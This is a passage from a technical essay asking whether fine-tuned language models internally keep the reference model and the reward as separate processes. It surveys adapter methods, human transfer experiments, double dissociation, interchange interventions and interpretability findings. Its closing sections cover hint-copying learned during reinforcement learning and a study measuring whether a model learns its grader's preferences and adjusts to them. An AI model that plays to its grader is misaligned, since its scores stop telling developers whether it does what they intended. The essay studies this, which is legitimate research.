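Attention lets each token use information from earlier ones, so it spreads this mixing across the text. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard adapter changes the inputs to all later layers and tokens. If it is switched on mid-conversation, the system has to process the whole conversation again. The researchers avoid this with an adapter that acts only on tokens after a chosen point, which leaves the original model's computation unchanged before that point. Such adapters sometimes need larger matrices to perform well. The researchers suggest that an ordinary adapter also changes how the network represents the earlier text, storing information there that later tokens can use.

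The amount of mixing varies. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) saves memory by storing xW once for several adapters that process the same text. This is exact in the first layer but approximate after that, because the adapters give later layers different inputs. In tests, the layers' inputs stayed more than 99.4% similar to the exact ones, and accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell by 1.6%, compared with 21% when the adapters reused all of the original model's stored results.

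Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, found smaller losses from reusing all of the original model's results. The original model processed each prompt except its last token, and an adapter took over from there. On 500 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8% with one adapter. With another that had a different random starting point, it fell by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without any adapter, the model solved only 8.4%, though all of its answers reached the length limit. So most of an adapter's benefit can survive even when it has no influence on how the network processes the prompt before its last token. However, this result comes from particular adapters and tasks, and storing an adapter in a separate file does not guarantee it.

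A model with an adapter does not compute the reference model's logits at any point in its forward pass. An engineer can get them by running the model again with the adapter off. DeRa combines these logits with the ones from the run with the adapter on.

### One function does not mean one process

*LoRA* also describes how to remove the split. Before deployment, an engineer can add AB to W and store only the sum, which makes the model as fast as one without an adapter. If W and AB were the single numbers 2 and 3, the separate version would compute 2x + 3x and the merged version 5x. For x = 4, the separate version adds 8 and 12 to get 20, and replacing the 12 with zero changes its answer to 8. The merged version multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, so it has no intermediate 12 to replace.

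The two versions give the same answer for every x, so mathematically they are the same function. DeRa is also one function. With λ fixed, it gives exactly one probability distribution for each text, and a user who saw only its answers would not know that two networks had produced them. A trained network can therefore be one function from text to probabilities without this ruling out two processes inside it, contrary to a common objection to the idea of two pulls. Neither a single output nor a difference between two models' logits can show whether a network runs one process or two.

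In the arithmetic example, compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip, often turn 5x into 4x + x, because multiplying by 4 only requires shifting binary digits. The chip then adds two quantities, but neither is 2x or 3x. Anyone who claims that a system runs two processes therefore has to name the two quantities. For a model trained on the KL-regularized objective, one would have to serve as the reference model's logits and the other as the reward's effect on them. Finding just any two quantities would be easy and would show very little, because a large network computes an enormous number of them and researchers can alter many of them one at a time.

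## Tests for separate components inside one network

To show that a fine-tuned network runs two processes, we have to specify two quantities and find both in a single set of unlabeled weights. Perception scientists have faced a similar problem with people. A person who draws on both past experience and what they currently see might hold the two separately and combine them anew each time, or might have learned good responses through practice without holding either separately.

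### Why near-optimal performance is weak evidence

In one standard task, a person has to find a coin that someone threw into a pond. Earlier throws have shown how widely this thrower's coins scatter around the middle of the pond, which gives the prior. Splashes on the surface give noisy evidence about the latest throw, which gives the likelihood. The best guess is a weighted average of the middle of the pond and the centre of the splashes, and the weight on the splashes is

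w = σp² / ( σp² + σL²/n )

where σp is the standard deviation of the throws, σL is the standard deviation of the splashes and n is the number of splashes. With five splashes and distances measured as fractions of the screen, the optimal weights for two throwers and two kinds of splashes are:

| Thrower | Tight splashes (σL = 0.06) | Wide splashes (σL = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (σp = 0.025) | 0.46 | 0.12 |
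| Inaccurate (σp = 0.085) | 0.91 | 0.62 |

In many tasks of this kind, people's weights come close to the optimal ones. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) argues that this is only weak evidence that people carry out a Bayesian calculation, and describes a very different process that also combines cues almost optimally. For example, a person could learn one weight by trial and error for each combination of thrower and splashes, and would then have the four numbers in the table but neither σp nor σL. In the same way, the lookup table reproduces π* without containing π0 or r.

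Poor performance doesn't settle whether a network has separate components either. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) describes "imperfectly optimal observers", who do the Bayesian calculation with a wrong estimate of the prior. These observers give wrong answers even though they represent the parts of the calculation separately.

Maloney and Mamassian propose transfer tests, in which the experimenter changes one ingredient and checks whether behaviour adjusts at once. Suppose someone has to estimate where a coin landed from its splash. If they already know how widely the thrower's coins scatter, they can combine that knowledge with a new kind of splash on the first trial. Someone relying on a lookup table would have to relearn, because the table has no entry for the new combination.

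### Transfer tests on people

In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked 26 people to find hidden octopuses on a screen. Black octopuses and white octopuses lived in different areas, and one colour was scattered more widely than the other. On each trial, eight dots gave noisy evidence about the octopus's position. The dots had low or medium scatter for the first 900 trials, and then the researchers added dots with high scatter. For the more widely scattered octopuses, the optimal weight on the dots falls from 0.85 at medium scatter to 0.58 at high scatter.

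The participants gave the new dots slightly less weight than the medium ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.103). They had learned the priors well. On trials without dots, the typical spread of their guesses was 1.4% of the screen width for one colour and 2.5% for the other, close to the true spreads. So a person can know a prior and still make little use of it when the evidence changes. The weight on the new dots also didn't fall over the next 600 trials, though one would expect it to if the participants were slowly filling in a table.

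In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 new participants that one octopus tends to stay in one area while the other moves around a lot. This time the weight on the new dots was significantly lower than on the medium ones (p = 0.034), but still far from optimal. With so few people, this is modest evidence that a hint about the structure of a task helps people transfer what they know.

Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, used the coin task and measured how complete the transfer was. Each of 96 participants learned two combinations over 400 trials, such as the accurate thrower with tight splashes and the inaccurate thrower with wide ones. In the test phase, one of the throwers appeared with both kinds of splashes. The researchers also stopped showing where the coin had landed, so participants could not relearn the task from its position. The transfer score is

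(new weight − learned weight) / (predicted new weight − learned weight)

A score of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. The predicted weight comes from the participant's own earlier behaviour, so a biased estimate of the prior does not count as a failure to transfer.

Suppose a participant has learned to give wide splashes a weight of 0.70 instead of the optimal 0.62. We would expect this from someone who takes the variance of the throws to be 0.0105 when it is really about 0.0072. If they locate the centre of the splashes as precisely as the statistics allow, they should give tight splashes a weight of 0.94. If they give them 0.82 instead, their score is 0.12 divided by 0.24, or about 0.5.

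The mean score was 0.59 for people who learned the two combinations one after the other and 0.46 for people who learned them interleaved, but the difference was not significant. Across both groups, the score was clearly above 0 and clearly below 1. In a second sample of 159 people, the medians were 0.52 and 0.50.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether transfer depends on the range of earlier experience. The experiment had only one thrower. Some participants learned with tight and wide splashes and then met medium ones, while others learned with tight and medium splashes and then met wide ones. The median score was 0.85 inside the learned range and 0.35 outside it. A larger sample gave 0.84 and 0.40, and in that sample the difference was statistically significant.

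An observer who held the prior separately should do equally well in both cases. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may instead learn a model that maps the evidence directly to a good response and works best close to past experience. Their data are mixed, because a Bayesian model also fitted better than a simple linear rule or a memory of past examples. The scores also become unstable when the learned weight is close to 1, as it usually was in this experiment, and the researchers had to exclude some participants as outliers.

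People have done better when only the reward changed. Maloney and Zhang describe experiments in which Trommershäuser and colleagues trained people for several hundred trials to touch a green circle on a screen within 700 milliseconds. The researchers then introduced penalties for touching a red circle that partly overlapped the green one. The best place to aim depends on how much a person's movements scatter, because someone who often misses by a centimetre should aim further from the red circle. Participants came close to the best aim for six arrangements of the circles. Their aim did not gradually improve over the first trials, so they seem to have combined what they already knew about their movements with the new reward.

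But participants made systematic errors when Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues later used two penalty areas of different value. In all these experiments, though, people could see the change before they responded, either as a new pattern of dots or as a newly marked penalty. An ordinary fine-tuned language model receives no such information about a change in its reward model.

### Networks tied to their training prior

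Amortized inference is a close parallel in machine learning. Researchers simulate many pairs of hidden causes and observations, then train a network to map an observation directly to the posterior distribution over causes. Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025) explain in *PriorGuide* that such a network is tied to the prior that generated its training examples.

Suppose a machine can have fault A or fault B, and both were equally common in the training examples. One sensor reading is twice as likely under A as under B, so the network learns to answer 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the machine moves to a factory where only 10% of faults are A, the correct answer for the same reading is 0.18 for A and 0.82 for B. The network still gives 2/3 and 1/3 because its input is the same.

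The usual remedy is to retrain the network on examples from the new prior. Another is to train it across many priors from the start and supply a description of the current one as an input. *PriorGuide* offers a way to leave the trained network alone and correct its answers, based on the relation

new posterior ∝ old posterior × (new prior / old prior)

For the two faults, the ratios are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Multiplying 2/3 and 1/3 by these ratios and rescaling gives 0.18 and 0.82. *PriorGuide* applies the same idea to diffusion models by adding a guidance term at every denoising step. It works only if the causes that are likely under the new prior also had reasonable probability under the old one, since the network has learned little about causes that were rare in its training data.

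The guidance term is a separate run-time process, much like the second network in DeRa, and the trained network still computes the old posterior. This case matters for language models because π* is also a product of two factors, and a network can learn to output such a product accurately without giving users any way to replace one of them. The prior may still have a separate place inside the network, but accurate outputs don't provide access to it.

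Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a network that takes a description of the prior and a description of the likelihood for each observation as separate inputs. Users can change any of these descriptions without retraining the network. An encoder turns each description into its own set of numbers. In the simplest statistical models, adding up such numbers can give the exact posterior. For harder models, the network lets the sets influence one another before adding them, because the best summary of the prior or any one likelihood depends on what the others make likely.

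Changing the prior leaves the encoded likelihoods unchanged at first but alters them in the following layers. The network's two inputs can be replaced separately, but by its later layers it no longer has two separate parts. Even full transfer would not show that the prior and the likelihoods remain separate all the way to the output.

### A transfer test for a fine-tuned language model

In the three-answer example, the reference probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Changing only the reward means keeping the reference probabilities and replacing the rewards. Changing only the prior means the reverse. The formula for π* gives an exact prediction in each case:

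| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| Rewards of B and C swapped | 0.286 | 0.603 | 0.111 |
| Reference probabilities of A and B swapped | 0.070 | 0.670 | 0.260 |

A model that has both ingredients should move immediately from the first row to one of the others. We could score a partial move as Lin and colleagues do, using the log odds of B against C. Swapping the rewards of B and C should raise this number by 2, from −0.307 to 1.693. If it rose by only 1, the transfer score would be 0.5.

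The change is hard to make because the deployed network uses neither the reward model nor the reference model. Replacing them after training has no effect, and retraining would defeat the purpose of the test.

Announcing the new reward in the prompt, for example by writing that short answers are now better, changes the reference probabilities as well as the rewards, because the reference model also responds to instructions. If the answers become shorter, the model may just be following an instruction as it would have before fine-tuning.

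A researcher could instead make the reward depend on a meaningless code at the start of each prompt, with one code for brevity and another for formality. Before fine-tuning, the researcher checks that the reference model ignores the codes, so that they change only the reward. Fine-tuning then covers many topics with both codes, but recipes only with the brevity code. Afterwards, the researcher tests the model on recipes with the formality code. The predicted distribution for this new combination is the reference model's distribution over recipes, tilted by the formality reward.

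If the model passed, it would have learned something about formality that does not depend on the topic, but the reference model's part would remain untested. To change only the prior, the researcher would need to replace the reference model's tendencies for the same prompt, perhaps with those of a newer pretrained model. Portable Reward Tuning allows this because its reward is in a separate network. A single fine-tuned network has no separate part that can be replaced with a newer model.

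### Testing unseen trade-off weights

Another test uses a model that receives the trade-off weight as an input. For example, Meng and colleagues trained a student network to imitate guided image generation, with the guidance strength as an input. One could similarly train a language model on several values of 1/β, the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, and then test it on values not used in training.

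In the three-answer example, the logarithm of C's odds against A is −1.946 + 2/β. If training covers weights (1/β) of 0.5, 1 and 2, the model learns values of −0.946, 0.054 and 2.054. At an unseen weight of 1.5, the correct value is 1.054. A program that stored only the values at 1 and 2 could get this by averaging them, without storing π0 or r. A weight of 4 is outside the trained range, and the correct value there is 6.054. Given the results for people, researchers should report scores inside and outside the range separately.

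Even the test outside the range has a flaw. For complete answers, the correct log odds lie on a straight line, so a program could pass at every weight by drawing a line through two stored points and extending it.

For single tokens, the line is no longer straight, and even a system that runs two processes can fail to match the ideal optimum. DeRa runs two processes, but in the earlier example of answers that begin with X or Y, it gave X a probability of 70%, while the ideal optimum gives 79%. A researcher who wants to know how a model computes its answers should therefore compare its outputs with the predictions of several possible computations, as well as with the ideal optimum.

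Lin and colleagues argue that a transfer test shows what kind of strategy a person uses, but not which algorithm carries it out. With a network, researchers can go beyond such tests by interfering with the computation itself.

### Damage and double dissociation

The simplest way to interfere is to disable part of the network and see what it can no longer do. Suppose that disabling one group of neurons made a fine-tuned model ignore people's preferences but left its text fluent, while disabling another group made its text incoherent but did not stop it from following those preferences. This might suggest, but would not prove, that the first group is the reward part and the second the pretraining part.

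This pattern is a double dissociation, like that between the two patients with opposite speech deficits. A single dissociation is weaker evidence of separate components. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but run badly because running demands more of the same knee. An opposite deficit in another patient rules out the simplest form of this explanation, but it does not show that each ability has its own module.

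Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, demonstrated this with a network that modeled patients with a reading disorder. The network learned to go from a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports that one patient with the disorder read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, while another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

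Plaut damaged two sets of connections in a network that mapped the spelling of words to their meaning. Damage to the direct route from spelling to meaning mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to a clean-up loop, which refined the network's rough first estimate of the meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. But the network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, such as size, colour and location, so the clean-up loop helped them more. Abstract words had fewer features and depended more on the direct route.

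Parts shared by both tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that task 1 gets 80% of its performance from part U and 20% from part V, and that task 2 gets 20% from U and 80% from V. Removing U leaves task 1 at 20% and task 2 at 80%, while removing V leaves task 1 at 80% and task 2 at 20%. These removals reveal two real parts, but both tasks use each of them.

Chance can also produce opposite deficits. In Plaut's network, random damage to either set of connections sometimes impaired the other type of word more. Malharin and colleagues found the same kind of result in a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They trained the network ten times from different starting weights, made ten copies of each trained version, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but some copies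 showed the reverse at every level of damage. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* examines another network with a single mechanism and describes such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve.

Bullinaria is more sceptical of these demonstrations. In a small network, a single unit can contribute so much to an output that it acts almost as a module, and removing it has erratic effects. In the larger networks Bullinaria examined, where information was spread over many units, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, with words that followed regular patterns surviving damage better than exceptions. Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result, but thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules".

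Modern language models are much larger than any of these networks, so erratic effects of single units may matter less, but the problem of shared parts remains at any size. Writing fluent text and writing text that people prefer both require grammar, knowledge of the topic and a sense of what the user asked. If the two tasks depend on these abilities to different degrees, damage in two places could produce opposite deficits even in a network that never computes the reference model's logits or the reward's effect on them.

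### Swapping parts between two runs

Interchange interventions test whether a specific part of a network's internal state carries a certain quantity. A researcher runs the network on one input, records that part of its state, and copies it into a run on another input. If the part carries the quantity, the output should change exactly as it would if only that quantity had changed.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of items and has to decide whether the pairs agree, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and then compares the two results.

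| Run | Items | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | a, a, b, c | Yes | No | No |
| Second input | d, e, f, f | No | Yes | No |
| First input with the left result from the second | – | No | No | Yes |

The network should answer "no" to each input alone but "yes" after the swap, so a network that repeated either original answer would fail. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which it gives the predicted answer.

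Causal abstraction is the general idea behind this measure. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. This is stricter than requiring the two to give the same answers. When the algorithm combines two quantities, causal abstraction also captures the three conditions for two processes.

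The algorithm to test in a fine-tuned model adds a reward effect to each reference logit. For example, one prompt might have reference logits of 1, 2 and 0 for Paris, Lyon and Nice, and reward effects of 2, −1 and 0, so the sum favours Paris. Another might have reference logits of 0, 0 and 4 and reward effects of 0, 1 and 1, so the sum favours Nice. Copying only the reward effects from the second run into the first should give 1, 3 and 1, and the model should answer Lyon, which neither prompt produces by itself.

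The researcher also has to know what to copy, because a network need not store each quantity in its own neurons. If a reference value is 2 and a reward effect is 1, one neuron might hold their sum, 3, and another the reference value minus the reward effect, 1. Changing only the reward effect to 5 would change the neurons to 7 and −3. The reward effect is half the difference between the two neurons' values, so neither neuron is enough to recover it alone.

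Researchers therefore transform the internal state before the swap and reverse the transformation afterwards. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, in which an optimizer looks for the transformation that makes the swaps work best. The original version allowed only linear transformations, such as rotations. This assumes that networks store information in a linear form, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't.

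### When the mapping does the work

Allowing any reversible transformation would keep the search from missing a quantity in an unusual form, but it would also make the method uninformative. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some reversible transformation makes the algorithm fit the network.

The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that at every layer some internal state leads to each possible output. The transformation can then recover the input from the internal state and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, it can produce a state that the later layers turn into the required answer.

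In the merged adapter, for example, weights of 2 and 3 are combined into 5, so the program turns an input of 4 directly into 20. An analyst's mapping could divide 20 by 5 to recover the input, compute the two parts as 8 and 12, replace the 12 with zero and write 8 back into the program. The output would be 8, as the two-part algorithm predicts, but only the mapping would have computed the two parts. Sutter and colleagues' transformations must be reversible, so they are more restricted than this mapping, but the internal states of large networks still allow a similar trick.

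Their experiments show that an optimizer can find such transformations in practice. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, linear transformations gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the results of the two pair checks are no longer separate there. With nonlinear transformations, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, but it also exceeded 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

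Sutter and colleagues then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the correct name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is Juana. The algorithm's single variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With nonlinear transformations, randomly initialized models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task.

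The complexity of the transformation was still informative. In the largest model, a powerful transformation worked nearly perfectly throughout training, while simpler ones succeeded only as training went on, and a linear one came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. So a simple mapping that works in a trained network but fails in an untrained one is evidence, provided that the network stores the information in a form the mapping can reach.

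The theorem shows only that a suitable transformation exists, not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. One algorithm, which copied the first item, stayed at about 50% accuracy even with nonlinear transformations. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the transformation they used. Held-out examples are a useful but insufficient safeguard, because the high scores for random networks also came from held-out examples.

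A researcher searching for two processes in a fine-tuned model should therefore fix the permitted kind of transformation in advance and run the same search where it ought to fail. One such control is a network with random weights. Another is the reference model before fine-tuning, whose output cannot yet reflect the reward. A third control replaces the reference logits with those of an unrelated network. If the method finds this decomposition as easily as the one with the reference logits, it has shown only that one set of logits can always be written as another set plus a difference.

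## What has been found inside fine-tuned language models

Researchers usually study what training changed in a fine-tuned model. They rarely test the fifth claim directly, which would require finding one part of the network that supplies the reference model's logits and another that supplies the reward's effect on them, then checking whether altering either part changes the answer as expected if the two are added together. Their results are still relevant to the claim because they show what kinds of parts these networks contain and how some of those parts compete.

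### Old abilities and thin changes

Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour while leaving most of what it learned earlier in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They took small transformers with known abilities, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string, and fine-tuned them on a different task. The old ability seemed to vanish, but it came back when they removed a small number of neurons or trained the model for a few more steps on a related task. They call the change a "wrapper" around the old ability.

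The wrapper and the ability are separate enough that someone can remove one and keep the other. But the fine-tuning was supervised, so the two parts cannot have come from a reward and a penalty.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model mainly through a low-rank change to its weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), one dominant component of the weight change recovered over 99% of the gains in reasoning by itself, and the pattern held across eight language models and seven training algorithms. This component has rank one. It measures a layer's input along one direction and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the output, so if the measurement is 3, the layer adds three times the vector.

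Any KL penalty contributed to the same weight changes as the reward, and a rank-one summary of those changes does not separate the two contributions. This component also mixes with the original weights, as an adapter does. For both reasons, it should not be called the reward part of the network.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could route different problems to different strategies already in the pretraining data, which suggests what a small change to a model might accomplish. Choosing a strategy sometimes contributed more than getting better at it. For example, a model that has learned both to guess and to calculate could raise its score by calculating when guessing tends to fail. Such a model would have one part that selects a strategy and another that solves the problem, but the two would not conflict.

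Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to the KL-regularized objective in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They first located neurons in GPT-2 medium that make toxic words more likely by adding certain vectors to the network's internal state. They then trained the model with DPO, whose loss contains the reference model's probabilities. Training lowered the model's toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from about 0.45 to about 0.21, but the vectors hardly changed. Small adjustments across many weights had shifted the internal state so that it activated those neurons less. When the researchers made seven of the neurons easier to activate, the score rose back to about 0.46.

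The fine-tuned network computes only the shifted activations, although it closely resembles an old model plus a correction. The vectors come from pretraining, the shift comes from preference training, and someone can act on the neurons directly. But suppose a toxic neuron had an activation of 2 in the original network and the shift lowers it to 0.3. The fine-tuned network computes only the 0.3, and getting the 2 requires running the original network. The vectors are also just a small part of the reference model and are far from enough to produce its logits.

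Other researchers compare a base model and its fine-tuned version feature by feature. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a small additional network that describes the internal states of both models with one list of features, each with its own strength in each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They found that standard crosscoder training made many features look exclusive to the chat model even though the base model had them too. With a better method, the features that remained exclusive responded to things like false information and personal questions to the assistant.

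The comparison does not support treating the shared features as the reference model and the exclusive ones as the contribution of reward. Chat training usually includes supervised examples, which can create new features without any reward, and reward can strengthen a feature that both models share. The tool also produced the false exclusives, which would have looked like a separate part of the chat model.

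### A default reply and the features that suppress it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compete during a forward pass. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation made of more readable features, then traced which features influenced which others. They checked the results by turning features up or down in the original model.

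When a user asks the assistant a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and makes the model more likely to decline. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that respond to well-known names suppress this default, and the model answers basketball. If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default stays active and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers turned on the known-entity features for Batkin, or suppressed the "can't answer" features, the model made up an answer.

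This roughly meets the three conditions for two processes, because each group of features has its own activity, researchers can change either group, and doing so shifts the reply in the expected direction. But the researchers say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

However, the two groups do not match the reference-model and reward terms of the KL-regularized objective, even though pretraining could teach a model to recognize familiar names and declining by default belongs to the assistant's role. A reward for accurate replies favours both groups, because answering about Jordan and declining about Batkin both score well. A KL penalty favours whatever the reference model would have written, and a base model may well invent a career for Batkin. The balance between the two groups also depends on how familiar the name is, whereas β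 is the same for every question.

### Neurons that predict success

The most direct search for something like reward inside a language model is by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They looked for "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will eventually answer correctly, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks sudden changes in the chance of a correct answer. The names come from neuroscience, but a neuron here is one number in the network's internal state at a given layer.

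To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that uses one layer's internal state to predict whether the model will succeed. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and checked whether it still worked. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, less than 1% of the neurons predicted success on two sets of mathematics problems about as well as all of them did, even before the model had written any of its answer.

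They then zeroed out the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version and measured its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2%. For comparison, they zeroed out random neurons and neurons chosen by Wanda, a method that picks out important parts of a network without reference to reward.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Wanda's neurons removed |
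|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Removing neurons that help to predict the next token had almost no effect, leaving average accuracy at 76.4%. Removing value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed little, with one rising by 3.6 percentage points and the other falling by 3.0.

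These effects are large, but they do not show that the neurons carry a reward. Removing the neurons harmed mathematics more than factual recall, a single dissociation that could arise because mathematics is more sensitive to damage. Factual questions need short answers, while mathematics problems need many steps, and errors accumulate. If the damage adds a 1% chance of failure to each step, a one-step answer is still right 99% as often as before, but a 100-step solution is right only 37% as often. The researchers compared reasoning with recall at layer 2, where removing value neurons did the least harm to mathematics.

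Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary. They note that the selected neurons may vary with the answers used to train the probe and may overlap with unusually active neurons. Zeroing out a very active neuron could disrupt the network regardless of what information that neuron carries. The drop to 48.2% with Wanda's neurons in layer 3 shows that removing 1% of a layer can do serious damage even when the neurons are chosen without regard to reward.

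The probe may also partly detect how hard a question looks, rather than how likely the model is to succeed. When the researchers used value neurons to predict success across four models and two benchmarks, the average score was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62. For one small Qwen model on the mathematics problems, question length scored 0.77 and value neurons scored 0.71.

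If the interpretation is right, value neurons estimate how well the answer is going so far, which is one number for the current text. They would still not be the second quantity that the fifth claim requires, because adding the same number to every possible next token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 3.7, 1.7 and 0.7. To supply the reward's effect on the logits, the network would need a separate forecast for each possible token. If value neurons did carry that effect, removing them should also restore something like the base model's performance. The fall to 1.2% looks more like general damage, since the Qwen base models could already solve many such problems.

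These results also don't tie value neurons to the reward stage of training. Different teams trained two Qwen models from the same base with reinforcement learning, and the models' value neurons overlapped more than chance would predict. But both models could have inherited these neurons from the base, since a model can learn from ordinary text what a promising solution looks like.

### Testing the log-probability difference as a reward

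One comparison in the same paper is directly relevant to the formula for the ideal optimum. Xu and colleagues had models write solutions one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model generated four candidates, a scoring method selected one, and the model continued from it. One scoring method used the probe for dopamine neurons, and another used the fine-tuned model's log-probability minus the base model's.

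In theory, that difference should work well. For the ideal optimum, β times the difference for one step equals the change in the forecast of reward. This forecast is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over everything that could follow. In the earlier example of answers that begin with X or Y, with β = 1, the forecast is 1.240 at the start and 1.434 after X, so choosing X raises it by 0.194. The ideal optimum gives X a probability of 0.607, compared with 0.5 under the reference model, and log(0.607/0.5) is also 0.194.

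Averaged over three models, choosing candidates by the difference between the two networks' outputs led to correct answers on 63.5% of the problems, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 72.3% for the dopamine probe. Any fine-tuned model is the ideal optimum for some reward, but in these models that reward apparently was not a useful measure of progress towards a correct answer. So even subtracting one network's outputs from the other's, which involves no claim about mechanisms, did not recover the reward one would expect from the formula.

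### Traits that spread without a reward

A network can also learn something that merely tends to go along with reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how common a trait becomes during reinforcement learning when the reward does not target it. A trait can be any measurable property of an answer, such as politeness. If s is an answer's trait score, ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and T is the average trait score, then one update changes T by

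ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. The other term measures changes in the scores themselves and is zero when the score depends only on the text. This decomposition is the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average across generations under natural selection.

Suppose that in the three-answer example B and C happen to be polite and A is curt, but nobody rewards politeness itself. The reference model is polite 30% of the time. After the first training step, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.607, 0.259 and 0.135, so ω is about 0.867, 1.293 and 1.346. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.293 + 0.1 × 1.346 − 0.3, or about 0.093, so politeness rises to 39.3%. At the ideal optimum for β = 1, it reaches 64.7%.

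The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update that only shifts probability among answers the model could already give. Neither of its two terms matches the reward or the KL penalty, since any penalty affects ω along with the reward. The researchers could test only whether estimates from sampled answers follow the real changes, and which traits spread.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right across conditions, from 10% to 90%. After training, they asked 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, and measured how far the model's answers followed the hint. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The estimates from the Price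 equation closely matched the measured changes.

The likely explanation is that a model that is weak at arithmetic can earn more reward by copying a hint that is right half the time than by guessing blindly among four options, which is right 25% of the time. Copying the hint and doing the sum are two ways of reaching an answer, and they conflict when the hint is wrong. Both can earn reward, and neither amounts to staying near the reference model. The training method and the reward rule were the same in every condition with hints, so someone who knew only the formula could not have predicted which models would learn to follow hints.

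### What a model has learned about its grader

In graded tasks, a model may also learn about the grader. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want gives the same answers as one that works out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, so a model that merely has habits that earn high rewards does not qualify.

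The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so the models cannot just imitate descriptions of how AI systems behave.

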